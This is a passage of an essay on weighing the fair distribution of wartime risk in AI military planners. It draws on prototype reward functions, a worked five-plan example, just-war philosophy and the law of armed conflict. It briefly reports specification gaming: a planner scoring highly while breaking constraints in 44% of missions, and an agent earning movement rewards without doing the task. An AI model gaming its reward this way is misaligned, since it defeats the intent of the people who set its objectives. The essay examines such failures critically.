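# Building a fair distribution of wartime risk into AI planners

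## What an AI planner optimises, and where the spread of risk enters

An AI planner is software that compares possible courses of action and recommends or selects one. In war, this includes choosing which unit attacks, by which road and under how much artillery fire, and nearly every such choice moves danger from some people onto others. A planner instructed only to minimise deaths rates two plans as equally good if their likely death tolls are the same, even if one spreads the danger widely and the other concentrates it on a single unit or town. One response is to build a fairer spread of risk into the planner, which requires deciding before any battle begins what the software should count, and for whom.

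### Plans, forecasts, objectives and constraints

A planner starts with a set of possible plans and a forecast of what would follow from each. It ranks the plans by an objective, the quantity it tries to maximise or minimise. It may also have constraints, conditions a plan must meet however well it scores on the objective. Military staffs already work in roughly this order without AI. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a staff analysing its mission, developing several courses of action, wargaming them against the enemy's most likely move and picking one. The automated system it proposes would compare the candidates on probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability.

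A planner's objective defines what it values, and this is easiest to see when someone publishes the weights. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) gives them for CONCORD, an experimental planner for air strikes. Each CONCORD plan combines six settings, such as the route of the strike aircraft and the condition under which they turn back, and there are 8,640 possible combinations. A commercial wargame simulator supplies the outcomes. The score gives a weight of 0.40 to the share of target value destroyed and 0.35 to the share of crewed aircraft that survive, with smaller weights for things like fuel and time under threat. Bagci and colleagues call the weights "a modeling choice".

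Weights like these determine how much of one objective a planner will give up for another. Losing one crewed aircraft out of four lowers the score by 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 points, and destroying a further 22 per cent of the target value makes up for the loss. Constraints are meant to block such trades. CONCORD's constraints require at least 90 per cent of crewed aircraft to survive, and forbid landing with less than 15 per cent of fuel or entering closed airspace. When the researchers trained a planner on the score alone, it got the highest reward of any version they tried but broke a constraint in 44 per cent of its test missions.

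Battles are uncertain, so a limit of this sort can only bound how often a plan breaks it, and the protection this gives depends on which situations are averaged together. Bagci and colleagues give an example with a 5 per cent limit and two equally likely situations, A and B. A cautious plan never causes a violation in A but causes one 10 per cent of the time in B. Its average is exactly 5 per cent, so it passes, but every violation falls on the crews who fly in B. Similarly, in their simulator, a planner that met an average limit still broke the constraints almost four times too often in one scenario. Both cases show risk being spread unevenly, although nobody set out to study fairness. The score also ignores how risk is spread, because its survival term lumps together the crews who bomb the target and the crews who attack the air defences first. A plan therefore scores the same for survival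 whichever group it puts in danger.

### Five plans for one mission

Battle forecasts give the probabilities of different outcomes. A plan's expected deaths are the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. For example, if a plan has a 10 per cent chance of an ambush that kills 40 people, and nobody dies otherwise, its expected deaths are 0.1 × 40 = 4.

The same number comes out if one starts from the people in danger. Call one person's probability of dying under a plan that person's individual risk, *r*. A group's expected deaths *D* are then the sum of its members' individual risks:

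$$D = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$$

If all *n* members face the same danger, each has an individual risk of *D*/*n*.

In an invented case, a commander has five plans that would all achieve the mission. The people in danger are the 100 soldiers of North unit, the 100 soldiers of South unit and the 400 residents of a town, and everyone within a group faces the same risk. Each cell below gives the group's expected deaths, with the individual risk in brackets.

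| Plan | North unit (100) | South unit (100) | Town (400) | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 (30%) | 2 (2%) | 4 (1%) | 36 |
| 2 | 2 (2%) | 30 (30%) | 4 (1%) | 36 |
| 3 | 18 (18%) | 16 (16%) | 8 (2%) | 42 |
| 4 | 14 (14%) | 14 (14%) | 20 (5%) | 48 |
| 5 | 40 (40%) | 40 (40%) | 3 (0.75%) | 83 |

The simplest objective for a planner meant to save lives is the aggregate rule, which selects the plan with the fewest total expected deaths, regardless of who bears the risk. Here it rules out Plans 3, 4 and 5 and ties Plans 1 and 2 at 36. A soldier in North unit has a 30 per cent chance of death under Plan 1 and a 2 per cent chance under Plan 2, but the aggregate rule gives no basis for choosing between them. The software still has to return a plan, so the choice will probably depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the plans are listed. If the forecast for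 Plan 1 came out at 35.9 instead, the rule would put North unit in greater danger because of a difference of 0.1 expected deaths, which no forecaster of battles could credibly claim to detect.

The average risk among the 600 people is 6 per cent under either plan, but this hides how the risk is spread, and nobody in the table faces a risk of exactly 6 per cent. A planner can take the spread into account only if its forecasts keep the groups separate. Once a simulator adds 30, 2 and 4 and passes on only the total of 36, no later rule can recover how the risk was divided among the groups.

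### When one choice leads to another

The table treats a plan as a single choice. Real operations involve many, each made after seeing how the last one turned out, and the standard way to model them is the Markov decision process. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023), a survey that sets research on fair prediction beside research on ethical planning, defines it by four parts. There is a set of states (possible situations) and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) gives the immediate score for taking action *a* in state *s*. The solution is a policy, a rule that names an action for every state, and the best policy is the one with the largest expected total reward:

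$$E\left[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\dots\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and when it is 1, later rewards count in full. If γ is 1 and the reward at each step is minus the number of deaths at that step, then the best policy for an operation of fixed length is the one with the fewest expected deaths, which is the aggregate rule again. Each row of the table can stand for the result of following one policy from start to finish. Designers who know the transition probabilities and the rewards can compute the best policy directly. Otherwise, the software has to find a good one through reinforcement learning, which is a process of trial and error, usually in a simulator.

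The Markov assumption, that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, matters for fairness. Suppose North unit led yesterday's assault. Unless the designers record past danger in the state, today's choice cannot depend on it, and North unit may lead every assault of the campaign. The survey's worked example is a power plant that can cut off some neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. If its reward function counted only the total cost of outages, the best policy could well black out the same neighbourhood every evening because outages cost least there.

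*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a US Army Cyber Institute paper, publishes the rewards used to train a prototype that generates plans for small units. The software learns in a simulated village, with a squad of about ten soldiers on each side. It gains 0.45 points for each enemy killed and loses 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed. It gains another 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if its own squad is destroyed. The reward has no term for civilians. The 0.50 penalty is the same whoever dies, so sending one soldier to certain death carries the same expected penalty as exposing ten soldiers to a 10 per cent risk each. Leaving movement aside, a policy that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own ten soldiers scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5, well above a policy that never attacks.

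After nearly four hours of training, the baseline version had settled at an average of 7.75 points per attempt, with no enemies killed and no soldiers lost. Corbett attributes the failure to early convergence on paths that were only locally good. The points probably came from the movement rewards. Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy earns 0.002, which could add up to 10 over an attempt of up to 5,000 steps. The software got better at approaching the enemy because approaching was rewarded. Anyone who adds a fairness term to an objective should expect similar unintended results.

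### The argument for deferring to a better planner

AI planners might overcome these problems and, over many operations, achieve the same missions with fewer deaths than the commanders they advise. A commander who overrode such a planner would then be choosing a plan expected to kill more people. Some of them would have lived under the planner's plan, and the commander's wish to stay in charge is a poor justification for their deaths. On this argument, overriding a reliably better planner wrongs the people who die as a result, so commanders ought to defer to it.

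In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) want what they call justified confidence before anyone fields a military AI system, meaning test results across a wide range of conditions and a clear account of how the system fails. They worry that AI systems can do very well on situations like those in their training data and badly just outside them. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5 per cent of the time. No war offers 59 repeats of the same decision, so most of the evidence will have to come from simulators and can be no better than they are.

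There is little public evidence so far that planners save lives. In May 2026 Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the Iran war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Such a claim would support the argument for deferring to planners, but it comes from the service that used the tool and concerns aircraft. Other figures measure speed. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of coverage by the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that planning teams finished their mission analysis 36 per cent faster with AI, at equal or higher quality. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement by Scale AI, which builds such tools, presents the same figure as a cut in "strategic and operational planning time". Elsewhere Scale AI concedes that senior leaders still lack "credible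 proof" of which tools improve planning, and asks for trials that compare staffs with and without them. However, the argument for deferring is conditional on planners saving lives and does not require that they do so today. AI systems are also improving fast enough that it would be unwise to rest the case for override on their incompetence.

Even with perfect evidence, there is an objection to deferring to the planner, which is that fewer deaths in total may come from concentrating the danger on a few people. Suppose the planner recommends Plan 1 and the commander overrides it in favour of Plan 3. Expected deaths rise by 14 in South unit and by 4 in the town, and the argument for deferring is based on those 18 deaths. But expected deaths in North unit fall by 12. Overall, the override adds six expected deaths and lowers each North soldier's risk from 30 per cent to 18. Whichever plan goes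 ahead, somebody can complain that another would have been safer for them. The argument for deferring is hard to resist when the commander's plan is worse for every group. When it is worse for some and better for others, choosing by the totals presupposes that only the total matters, which is the point in dispute.

One proposed answer is to build fairness into the planner's objective. The commander still defers to the planner, but the planner weighs how the danger is distributed as well as how many people die, on the ground that nobody should have to bear far more than a fair share of it. Such a planner will sometimes choose a plan with more expected deaths than the minimum, and the additional people expected to die can object just as those 18 can. The proposal also leaves open whether a commander would still have any grounds for overriding the planner.

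### What armed forces use in late 2026

The proposal assumes that an AI planner has an objective that fairness can be built into. For most tools that armed forces use, outsiders cannot tell whether such an objective exists.

The United States publishes the most. Its Thunderforge programme, which began in 2025, aims to combine language models, simulations and automated wargaming for headquarters that plan across a whole region, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Defense One (2025) reported in May of that year that the Pacific command was about to use it in a large exercise, and by October 2026 *Media Monitor* listed it as in use in both the Pacific and European commands. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, through Palantir's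 data platform, Maven Smart System. Park and colleagues say Claude analysed intelligence and helped prioritise potential targets.

Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds", appeared in June 2026. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, noted lasting concerns about how to govern such agents. On ai.mil, the Pentagon's AI office describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November and kept its programmes running, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

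Other tools are still being tested. Soldiers tried COA-GPT, which uses generative AI to draft and compare courses of action, at an exercise in California in July, and the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) still describes it as an experimental testbed. More than 150 people took part in a March Air Force wargame that used an AI system named WarMatrix, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. Supply planning also affects who is in danger, because someone has to drive the convoys. The Marines were testing a "logistics decision engine" in August, according to Hlad's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026).

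None of these announcements states an objective. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises "the reduction of collateral risk" and human control of every decision, but doesn't name a quantity that the software maximises. Park and colleagues, who work on South Korean defence, observe that armed forces keep the details of such systems secret, which makes them hard for outsiders to judge. Official language does imply that somebody sets the aims, since the US defence definition of AI quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) refers to "human-defined objectives".

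The publicly available objectives belong to research prototypes like CONCORD and AGAMOTTO, or to benchmarks. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) scores invented plans as 0.5 times effectiveness, minus 0.3 times cost, minus 0.2 times risk, with risk as a single number. The scores in CONCORD, AGAMOTTO and this paper don't depend on which people bear the danger. This is weak evidence about secret systems, but it suggests that designers don't add a term for who bears the danger unless someone asks for it.

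With CONCORD, anyone can change a weight, rerun the comparison and see which plan ranks first. But several of the fielded tools may have no explicit objective, because they rest on language models, which produce plans as text. A user can tell a language model to spread the risk fairly, but the instruction doesn't set a rate for trading a soldier's safety against a resident's, and rewording the prompt may produce a different plan. Bagci and colleagues make the related complaint that COA-GPT and similar systems return plans quickly but without any tested probability that the plan breaks a limit.

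Language models also leave things out. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the documents a planning staff would receive in ten fictional crises, and graded their analyses against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model met 62 per cent of them. Across the main test, models met 58 per cent of the requirements that a document stated outright and 33 per cent of those that called for inference, and six in ten failures were omissions. The benchmark includes no analyses by human officers, so it does not show whether people do better. Omissions still make unfairness harder to detect, because a brief that leaves out the danger to the town gives a reviewer no false sentence to catch.

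The two kinds of software can work together. *IFPV* (2026) presents a system in which language-model agents draft an operational plan and a separate module checks it. The system raised mission success by 19.4 per cent and cut operational cost by 41.7 per cent compared with a language model planning in one step. A fairness rule could go into the checking stage, provided that something forecasts the deaths in each group under every draft. But the rule could rank only the drafts that the agents produced. If they proposed only Plans 1 and 2, one of the two units would face a 30 per cent risk whichever plan the rule ranked first.

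## Deciding what counts as a fair share of wartime risk

A fairness rule needs a standard of fairness, and the available standards conflict. Plan 3 has six more expected deaths than Plan 1, and Plan 4 has twelve more, so anyone who wants a planner to choose either one owes a justification to the additional people who would die.

### Whether the numbers decide

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek doubts that the size of a death toll matters in itself. He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. David might ask, "Worse for whom?" He would lose everything by dying, and none of the five would lose more. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. His argument removes the usual reason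 for preferring Plan 1 to Plan 3, which is that fewer people die. But it gives no reason to prefer Plan 3. At most, it supports letting chance decide who faces the danger.

The aggregative reply is that each further death is the loss of another whole life, and that these losses add up. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, points out that people already add up suffering within one life, for instance when they judge fifty minor headaches worse than a single migraine. He sees no reason why they can't also add up the headaches when fifty people have one each. He also holds that David may keep the drug if he owns it, because his own life is at stake, but that a stranger who holds the drug has no such excuse. A staff officer choosing between units is in the stranger's position, and so is an AI planner, which has no life of its own to favour.

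*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* takes a position between these views. It accepts that numbers count but allows that a coin toss may be better when the difference is tiny, as between a group of 1,000,000 and one of 1,000,001. That seems right for a planner that forecasts 35.9 deaths under one plan and 36 under another.

Contractualism offers a less radical reason for accepting more deaths. On this theory, which T. M. Scanlon did most to develop, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Many contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and favour the option where that complaint is weakest. They do not add together the small complaints of 400 residents to outweigh one soldier's large complaint.

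The strongest-complaint test sounds easy to program, but the result depends on how one measures a complaint. If the measure is the level of risk, Plan 3 is better than Plan 1, because nobody faces more than 18 per cent under Plan 3, while a North soldier faces 30 per cent under Plan 1. Plan 1 is better if the measure is how much safer a person would be under the other plan. A North soldier's complaint against Plan 1 is then worth 12 points, and a South soldier's complaint against Plan 3, which raises his risk from 2 to 16 per cent, is worth 14. Both measures favour Plan 4 over every other plan in the table, although five times as many residents die under it as under Plan 1. I would count that against the test, at least as a complete standard, because a resident's 5 per cent never outranks a soldier's 14, however many residents there are.

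*Save the Five*, a reply to Taurek, defends saving the greater number with an argument that is directly relevant to planning. In its example, the roll of a die has determined which one of six people is on a small island and which five are on a larger one, but nobody knows the result. Sending the only rescue ship to the larger island gives each person a five-in-six chance of rescue, compared with one in six if it goes to the smaller island. Taurek saw no objection to people agreeing on such a policy before they knew where they would be.

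The same reasoning works for soldiers who have not yet joined a unit. A recruit with an even chance of being assigned to North or South faces a 16 per cent risk under Plan 1 and 17 per cent under Plan 3, while a resident's risk rises from 1 per cent under Plan 1 to 2 per cent under Plan 3. Everybody is therefore safer under Plan 1 before the army assigns recruits, but afterwards North's soldiers know that they face a 30 per cent risk under that plan. *Save the Five* argues that learning a name or a face is too minor to cancel the duty to save more people. This is less convincing for military units, because the assignment lasts. A recruit who would accept an even chance of being assigned to North for one battle has not agreed to lead every assault of the campaign.

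### Soldiers and civilians

Most of the argument about sharing risk in war concerns soldiers and civilians. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, pilots flew above the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire, which made them safer but their bombing less accurate. NATO had no combat deaths. Eggert (2018), in *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention*, cites an estimate of 500 civilians killed, while Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, puts the number above a thousand. The sociologist Martin Shaw uses the term "risk-transfer war" for this style of fighting, in which Western governments choose tactics that keep their own soldiers safe, partly because casualties erode public support, and so shift the danger onto civilians where the fighting happens. This can happen without anyone targeting civilians. The calculations of a planner that ignores civilian deaths,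 as the AGAMOTTO prototype does, could lead to the same tactics.

Michael Walzer, who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks soldiers must try not to kill civilians, and must accept some risk in doing so. Having no wish to kill them isn't enough. His example, which Luban retells, is Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose task was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although Germans might have come out shooting. Walzer regards this as ordinary good soldiering.

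Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised an Israeli military college, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli major general, argued in 2005 that an army should give priority first to civilians who are nationals of its state or live under its control, then to its own soldiers, and then to all other civilians. A combatant, they wrote, is "a citizen in uniform", and the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him.

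If a programmer applied this ranking strictly, the choice of plan would depend on the residents' nationality. The ranking leads to Plan 5, in which 3 residents and 80 soldiers die, for a town of the army's own citizens, and to Plan 4, in which 20 residents and 28 soldiers die, for a foreign town outside the army's control.

Avishai Margalit and Walzer answered in 2009 with a series of cases in which Hezbollah has captured a kibbutz. In the first, Israeli troops retaking it must take care not to kill the Israelis inside, even at some risk to themselves. The later cases replace the Israelis with American Jews who came to support Israel, then with Americans who came to protest against it, and finally with Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields. Margalit and Walzer argue that the soldiers' duty is no weaker in any of these cases. Kasher and Yadlin objected that a kibbutz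 is under Israeli control, and Margalit and Walzer replied that troops who have to fight their way in do not control it.

In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, McMahan (2010) gives another argument against the ranking. Kasher and Yadlin derive a soldier's permission to harm noncombatants from the state's duty to protect its citizens. McMahan replies that a mother who sends her child on a dangerous errand has a duty to protect the child, but that duty doesn't entitle the child to harm bystanders along the way.

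Luban also sides with Margalit and Walzer, and his most useful contribution is to separate two kinds of protection. Soldiers have a special duty to protect their own people from the enemy, but they owe everyone protection from the soldiers' own fire. They may still take heroic risks for their compatriots, as long as the minimum care they take is the same for all civilians.

To ask how much risk that minimum involves, Luban compares what civilians would gain or lose with what soldiers would:

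$$\text{risk transfer ratio}=\frac{\text{extra risk to civilians}}{\text{risk that soldiers avoid}}$$

Suppose that shouting gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of injury if Germans are in the cellar, and that silence is certain to harm any civilians there. The ratio of the civilians' risk to his is then 2. If only one cellar in ten holds Germans, shouting carries a 5 per cent risk and the ratio rises to 20. Averaged over all the cellars it would be 18, since a tenth of them hold no civilians. Luban argues that soldiers may not choose tactics with a ratio above 1, because soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal worth. He calls this risk egalitarianism. He also thinks a soldier's vocation sometimes requires accepting a larger risk to spare civilians a smaller one. The size of the risk matters too, because a 50 per cent chance of injury would be too much to ask of Richards, while 5 per cent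 may not be.

In the five-plan case, moving from Plan 1 to Plan 4 saves four soldiers and kills sixteen more residents, a ratio of 4. Risk egalitarianism forbids this, but it is less clear whether it forbids moving from Plan 3 to Plan 4. That move saves six soldiers and kills twelve more residents, a ratio of 2, but it lowers the average soldier's risk by three points and raises each resident's by three, a ratio of 1. Luban applies his ceiling to risks in one place and to lives in another, and the two ratios differ whenever the groups differ in size.

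One objection is that soldiers are worth more than civilians because the mission needs them. Luban replies that this counts the soldier twice, as a person and as an asset, and the civilian only once. The soldier might go on to save lives, but the dead civilian might have been a surgeon. McMahan disagrees in part: if a just cause will fail without those soldiers, that can justify protecting them at greater cost to civilians. Luban calls such speculation make-believe. His objection is stronger against a planner that looks ahead than against the officers he had in mind, because the planner would automatically count the soldiers' future usefulness but not the civilians'. Losing a company today would lower its forecast of success tomorrow, but its forecasts would not include the patients the surgeon might have saved.

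He also refuses to count a public's dislike of casualties as a military reason. If it counted, an army whose public was less willing to accept casualties would be entitled to kill more foreign civilians.

### Liability, benefit and an equal starting point

Margalit and Walzer hold that a person's protection in war depends only on whether they are a civilian. McMahan thinks it also depends on what the person has done and stands to gain. Someone responsible for an unjust threat may be liable to harm, meaning that harming them to stop the threat does not wrong them. Soldiers who defend their country against aggression have usually done nothing to become liable, but a few civilians on the aggressor's side may have. Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, reaches a similar view from his experience as a US Army officer who fought in western Baghdad in 2005. He saw that the people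 most responsible for the conflict weren't bearing its harms, and he argues that unavoidable harm should fall on them. He accepts that even slight responsibility can make someone liable to very great harm if every other distribution is worse.

McMahan's argument about benefit concerns people who have done nothing wrong. In his example, a government holds 100 innocent civilians and plans to kill 50 of them at random. Soldiers can stop it in a way that will kill five of the captives or in a way that will kill five neutral civilians nearby. McMahan thinks they should endanger the captives, whose chance of survival would still rise from 50 to 95 per cent, while the neutral civilians would gain nothing. He calls people "expected beneficiaries" of an operation if it reduces their overall risk.

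This doesn't free soldiers to shift every risk onto the people they rescue. McMahan gives three reasons why soldiers should often bear the risk themselves. Taking risks is their job, as it is for police officers and firefighters. Killing someone is worse than letting someone die, even oneself. And soldiers defending their own country have ties to the civilians they defend. He concludes that NATO could have shifted some of the risk in Kosovo onto the Albanians it was protecting, but not nearly all of it.

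Christie (2017), in *Distributing Death in Humanitarian Interventions*, doubts that the argument holds in a long war. Suppose minority A stands to benefit when the war begins, but some years later minority B needs rescuing and A only loses from the fighting. McMahan fixes people's status as beneficiaries when the strategy is adopted, since they had reason to want it then. Christie asks why people who never consented should be bound by reasons they no longer have. Updating their status before every attack doesn't help, because many attacks make the people nearby less safe, and those people would no longer count as beneficiaries. He adds that if the appeal is to a policy everyone had reason to accept in advance, people had reason even earlier to accept one that simply minimises harm to the innocent.

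Eggert's objection is more basic. The captives "benefit" only in that the operation may stop a wrongful threat against them. She argues that being the victim of one wrong can't make it more acceptable to put a person at further risk. This seems to me a strong point against giving beneficiaries a lower weight by default, but it is weaker in McMahan's hostage case, where the five deaths must fall on someone.

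The inputs would also be hard to find. To determine whether the town's residents are beneficiaries, a planner needs a forecast of what will happen to them if the army does nothing, which the five-plan table doesn't contain. Liability is even harder to determine, because each side's programmers will think their own cause is just. McMahan himself wants the law to forbid all intentional attacks on civilians, whatever their moral liability, because soldiers in unjust wars almost always believe they are in the right.

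The philosopher Sara Van Goozen starts from the egalitarian presumption that soldiers in a just war and the civilians around them have equal claims to be spared unintended harm, unless there is a reason to the contrary. She treats the problem as one of fair distribution and sets liability aside. Commanders have to trade off sparing civilians, protecting their soldiers and completing the mission, and she objects to always putting soldiers' protection first. Her approach places heavy but limited demands on soldiers. It appeals to programmers because it supplies a default when nobody knows who is guilty or who will benefit.

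How much of this dispute matters depends on the plans available. Let *w* be the weight of a resident's death when a soldier's death counts as 1. The weighted totals are:

- Plans 1 and 2: 32 + 4*w*
- Plan 3: 34 + 8*w*
- Plan 4: 28 + 20*w*
- Plan 5: 80 + 3*w*

Plans 1 and 2 tie for the lowest total for every *w* between 0.25 and 48. People who disagree sharply about how to weigh soldiers against civilians could agree on this pair of plans, but they would still have no basis for choosing between the North and South units.

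### Sharing danger within a force

Soldiers accept danger as part of their role, but this doesn't settle which soldiers should go first. McMahan traces the duty to take risks partly to consent, since people who enlist in peacetime know what the job involves. Conscripts can also have the duty if the conscription is just. Unjustly conscripted soldiers may not have it, and McMahan is unsure about people who enlist because poverty leaves them little choice. He is discussing what soldiers owe civilians, but if the same distinctions applied to what soldiers owe each other, a planner would have some reason to send willing volunteers ahead of unjustly conscripted soldiers.

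Even a volunteer agreed only to go where the army needed him, which is not quite agreeing to take the risk whenever that would minimize total losses. The problem is worse for soldiers in skilled units. If North unit would lose 30 soldiers leading the attack and South would lose 32, North goes under the aggregate rule, and will keep going for as long as it is better at the job.

Rotating the units is the obvious remedy, but it can increase total deaths. Suppose the force has to mount the same attack twice, each survivor's risk is the same the second time, and nobody replaces the dead. If North leads both attacks, each of its soldiers has a 51 per cent chance of dying over the two, against 4 per cent in South. If the units take turns, everyone's chance is 31.4 per cent. Expected deaths among the soldiers rise from about 55 to 63, however, because about 98 South soldiers face the higher risk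 in the second attack instead of 70 from North. Under the aggregate rule, North's earlier losses therefore count as a reason to send North again.

Should soldiers who have already faced more risk face less later? Parfit, discussing who should be spared pain, writes that "past pains count": people who suffered yesterday have a stronger claim to be spared today. A case of McMahan's seems to point the other way. A man whom an attacker has already beaten may not save himself from further harm by breaking a bystander's arm on the grounds that he has suffered enough. But the bystander was not involved, whereas South's soldiers have the same job as North's, so the case does not exempt them from sharing the risk.

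A harder problem is that Parfit is talking about suffering, and a soldier who came through the first attack unhurt may have suffered little except fear. Those who lost most are dead, and resting their unit does nothing for them. It seems better to count the danger each soldier runs over the whole campaign, because a split of 51 per cent against 4 is very unequal whoever survives.

### What the law requires

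The law of armed conflict limits these choices but doesn't settle them. It has three main rules on the conduct of attacks. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Precautions require them to do everything feasible to check their targets and to choose means and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That wording comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States hasn't ratified, though Hurka notes in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* that the US military accepts very similar language.

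The protocol gives no formula for sharing risk and, as Luban explains, never defines "feasible". Some states at the negotiations took it to mean whatever was practicable in the circumstances, including those affecting the success of military operations, but the Red Cross commentary rejected that reading as too broad. Protecting one's own soldiers can count as a military advantage, but the protocol doesn't say how much. Luban infers that an attacker may never trade more than one civilian life for each soldier's life saved, though the treaty itself states no such ratio and sets no numerical limit on civilian deaths. It also doesn't distinguish between one's own civilians and the enemy's, which is a difficulty for Kasher and Yadlin.

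The statute of the International Criminal Court is looser, making an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" military advantage. Luban warns against treating this as the standard of right conduct, since its purpose is to decide whom to convict. A programmer who copied it into a planner would make that mistake.

McMahan compares two attacks that are equally likely to succeed. One would kill two civilians and no soldiers, and the other would kill no civilians and four soldiers. The first can satisfy the traditional just war principles of discrimination, necessity and proportionality, but that doesn't settle whether the soldiers may choose it. He concludes that just war theory needs a new principle for distributing harm. The legal rules leave a similar gap in the five-plan case. Plan 4 may be unlawful if its 20 expected civilian deaths are excessive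 for what the mission achieves, or if Plan 1 is a feasible way to avoid most of them. But the three rules exist to protect civilians, and they don't specify how a commander should divide danger between North and South. Whether software could judge proportionality is a separate problem, since Hurka's attempt to clarify it doesn't produce conditions that anyone could apply mechanically.

### What each standard would tell a programmer

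Assuming that all five plans are lawful, the standards translate into different instructions.

| Standard | Instruction | What the planner must know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | Make the gap between the highest and lowest individual risk as small as possible | Each group's individual risk | Plan 4, with a gap of 9 points |
| Risk weighted by liability | Multiply each group's expected deaths by a weight, lower for people who are liable and, on McMahan's view, for beneficiaries | Who is responsible for the threat, and what happens without the mission | Plans 1 and 2 tie if a resident's weight is between 0.25 and 48 times a soldier's |
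| Priority for civilians | Minimise civilian deaths before considering soldiers | Who is a civilian | Plan 5, or Plan 3 if no soldier may face a risk above 20 per cent |
| No distributive term | Minimise total expected deaths | Only the total for each plan | Plans 1 and 2 tie |

The instruction to equalise risk needs a safeguard. A sixth plan that exposed all 600 people to a 14 per cent risk would have no gap, so it would rank above Plan 4. It would kill 84 people, 56 of them in the town, without making any soldier or resident safer.

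## Choosing the groups and the measure of risk

People who agree on a standard of fairness can still end up with different plans, because they may disagree about whose risks the planner should compare and what it should count as harm. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023), a paper on fairness metrics in machine learning, treats these as value choices separate from the choice between equality and some other pattern. In the five-plan case, these choices are enough to change the result. For example, a rule that makes the worst figure for any group as low as possible selects different plans under two different measures.

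| Plan | Highest individual risk | Most expected deaths in one group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 30% | 30 |
| 3 | 18% | 18 |
| 4 | 14% | 20 |
| 5 | 40% | 40 |

The rule picks Plan 4 if we measure harm by risk, but Plan 3 if we measure it by deaths. The choice changes because the town's 20 deaths under Plan 4 are the largest toll in any group, even though they amount to a risk of only 5 per cent among 400 people.

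If a planner compares death counts, its choice can depend on how the groups are drawn. If someone registers the town as two districts of 200 people, with ten deaths in each, the largest toll under Plan 4 drops to 14 and the rule now selects Plan 4, although nobody is any safer. An even split like this leaves the risks unchanged, which is a good reason to judge the spread of danger by risk. But risk alone ignores how many people bear it, so 14 per cent for a single scout counts the same as 14 per cent for a hundred soldiers. A planner that uses risk to judge fairness still needs the total number of deaths in its objective.

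### Individuals or groups

The table assumes that everyone in a group faces the same danger, which would rarely be true of a real town. Suppose all 20 residents who die under Plan 4 live in one neighbourhood of 80 people. The risk there is 25 per cent, so Plan 3 becomes the choice under the rule that minimises the highest risk. Even if all eight of the town's deaths under Plan 3 were in that neighbourhood, its risk would be 10 per cent, well below North unit's 18 per cent.

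Merging groups can hide unequal risks just as much. If the planner treats the 200 soldiers as one force, their average risk is 16 per cent under Plan 1 and 17 per cent under Plan 3. If the army's lawyers then rejected Plan 4 because of the civilian deaths, a planner following the rule would choose Plan 1 or Plan 2 and expose one unit to a 30 per cent risk.

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* describes a standing division in the research between individual fairness, which means treating similar people similarly, and group fairness, which means treating different groups similarly. Designers cannot avoid groups by comparing individuals, because no forecaster can observe one person's probability of death. A simulator estimates the risk to people in a certain place, doing a certain job, at a certain hour, and each such description defines a group. Designers can only choose how fine the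 groups are. Finer groups hide fewer differences in risk, but there is less evidence about each group. The distinctions most worth making are probably those that affect the danger, such as which street people live on, whether they have a cellar and whether they are able to leave.

### Fair to every listed group, unfair to some of their members

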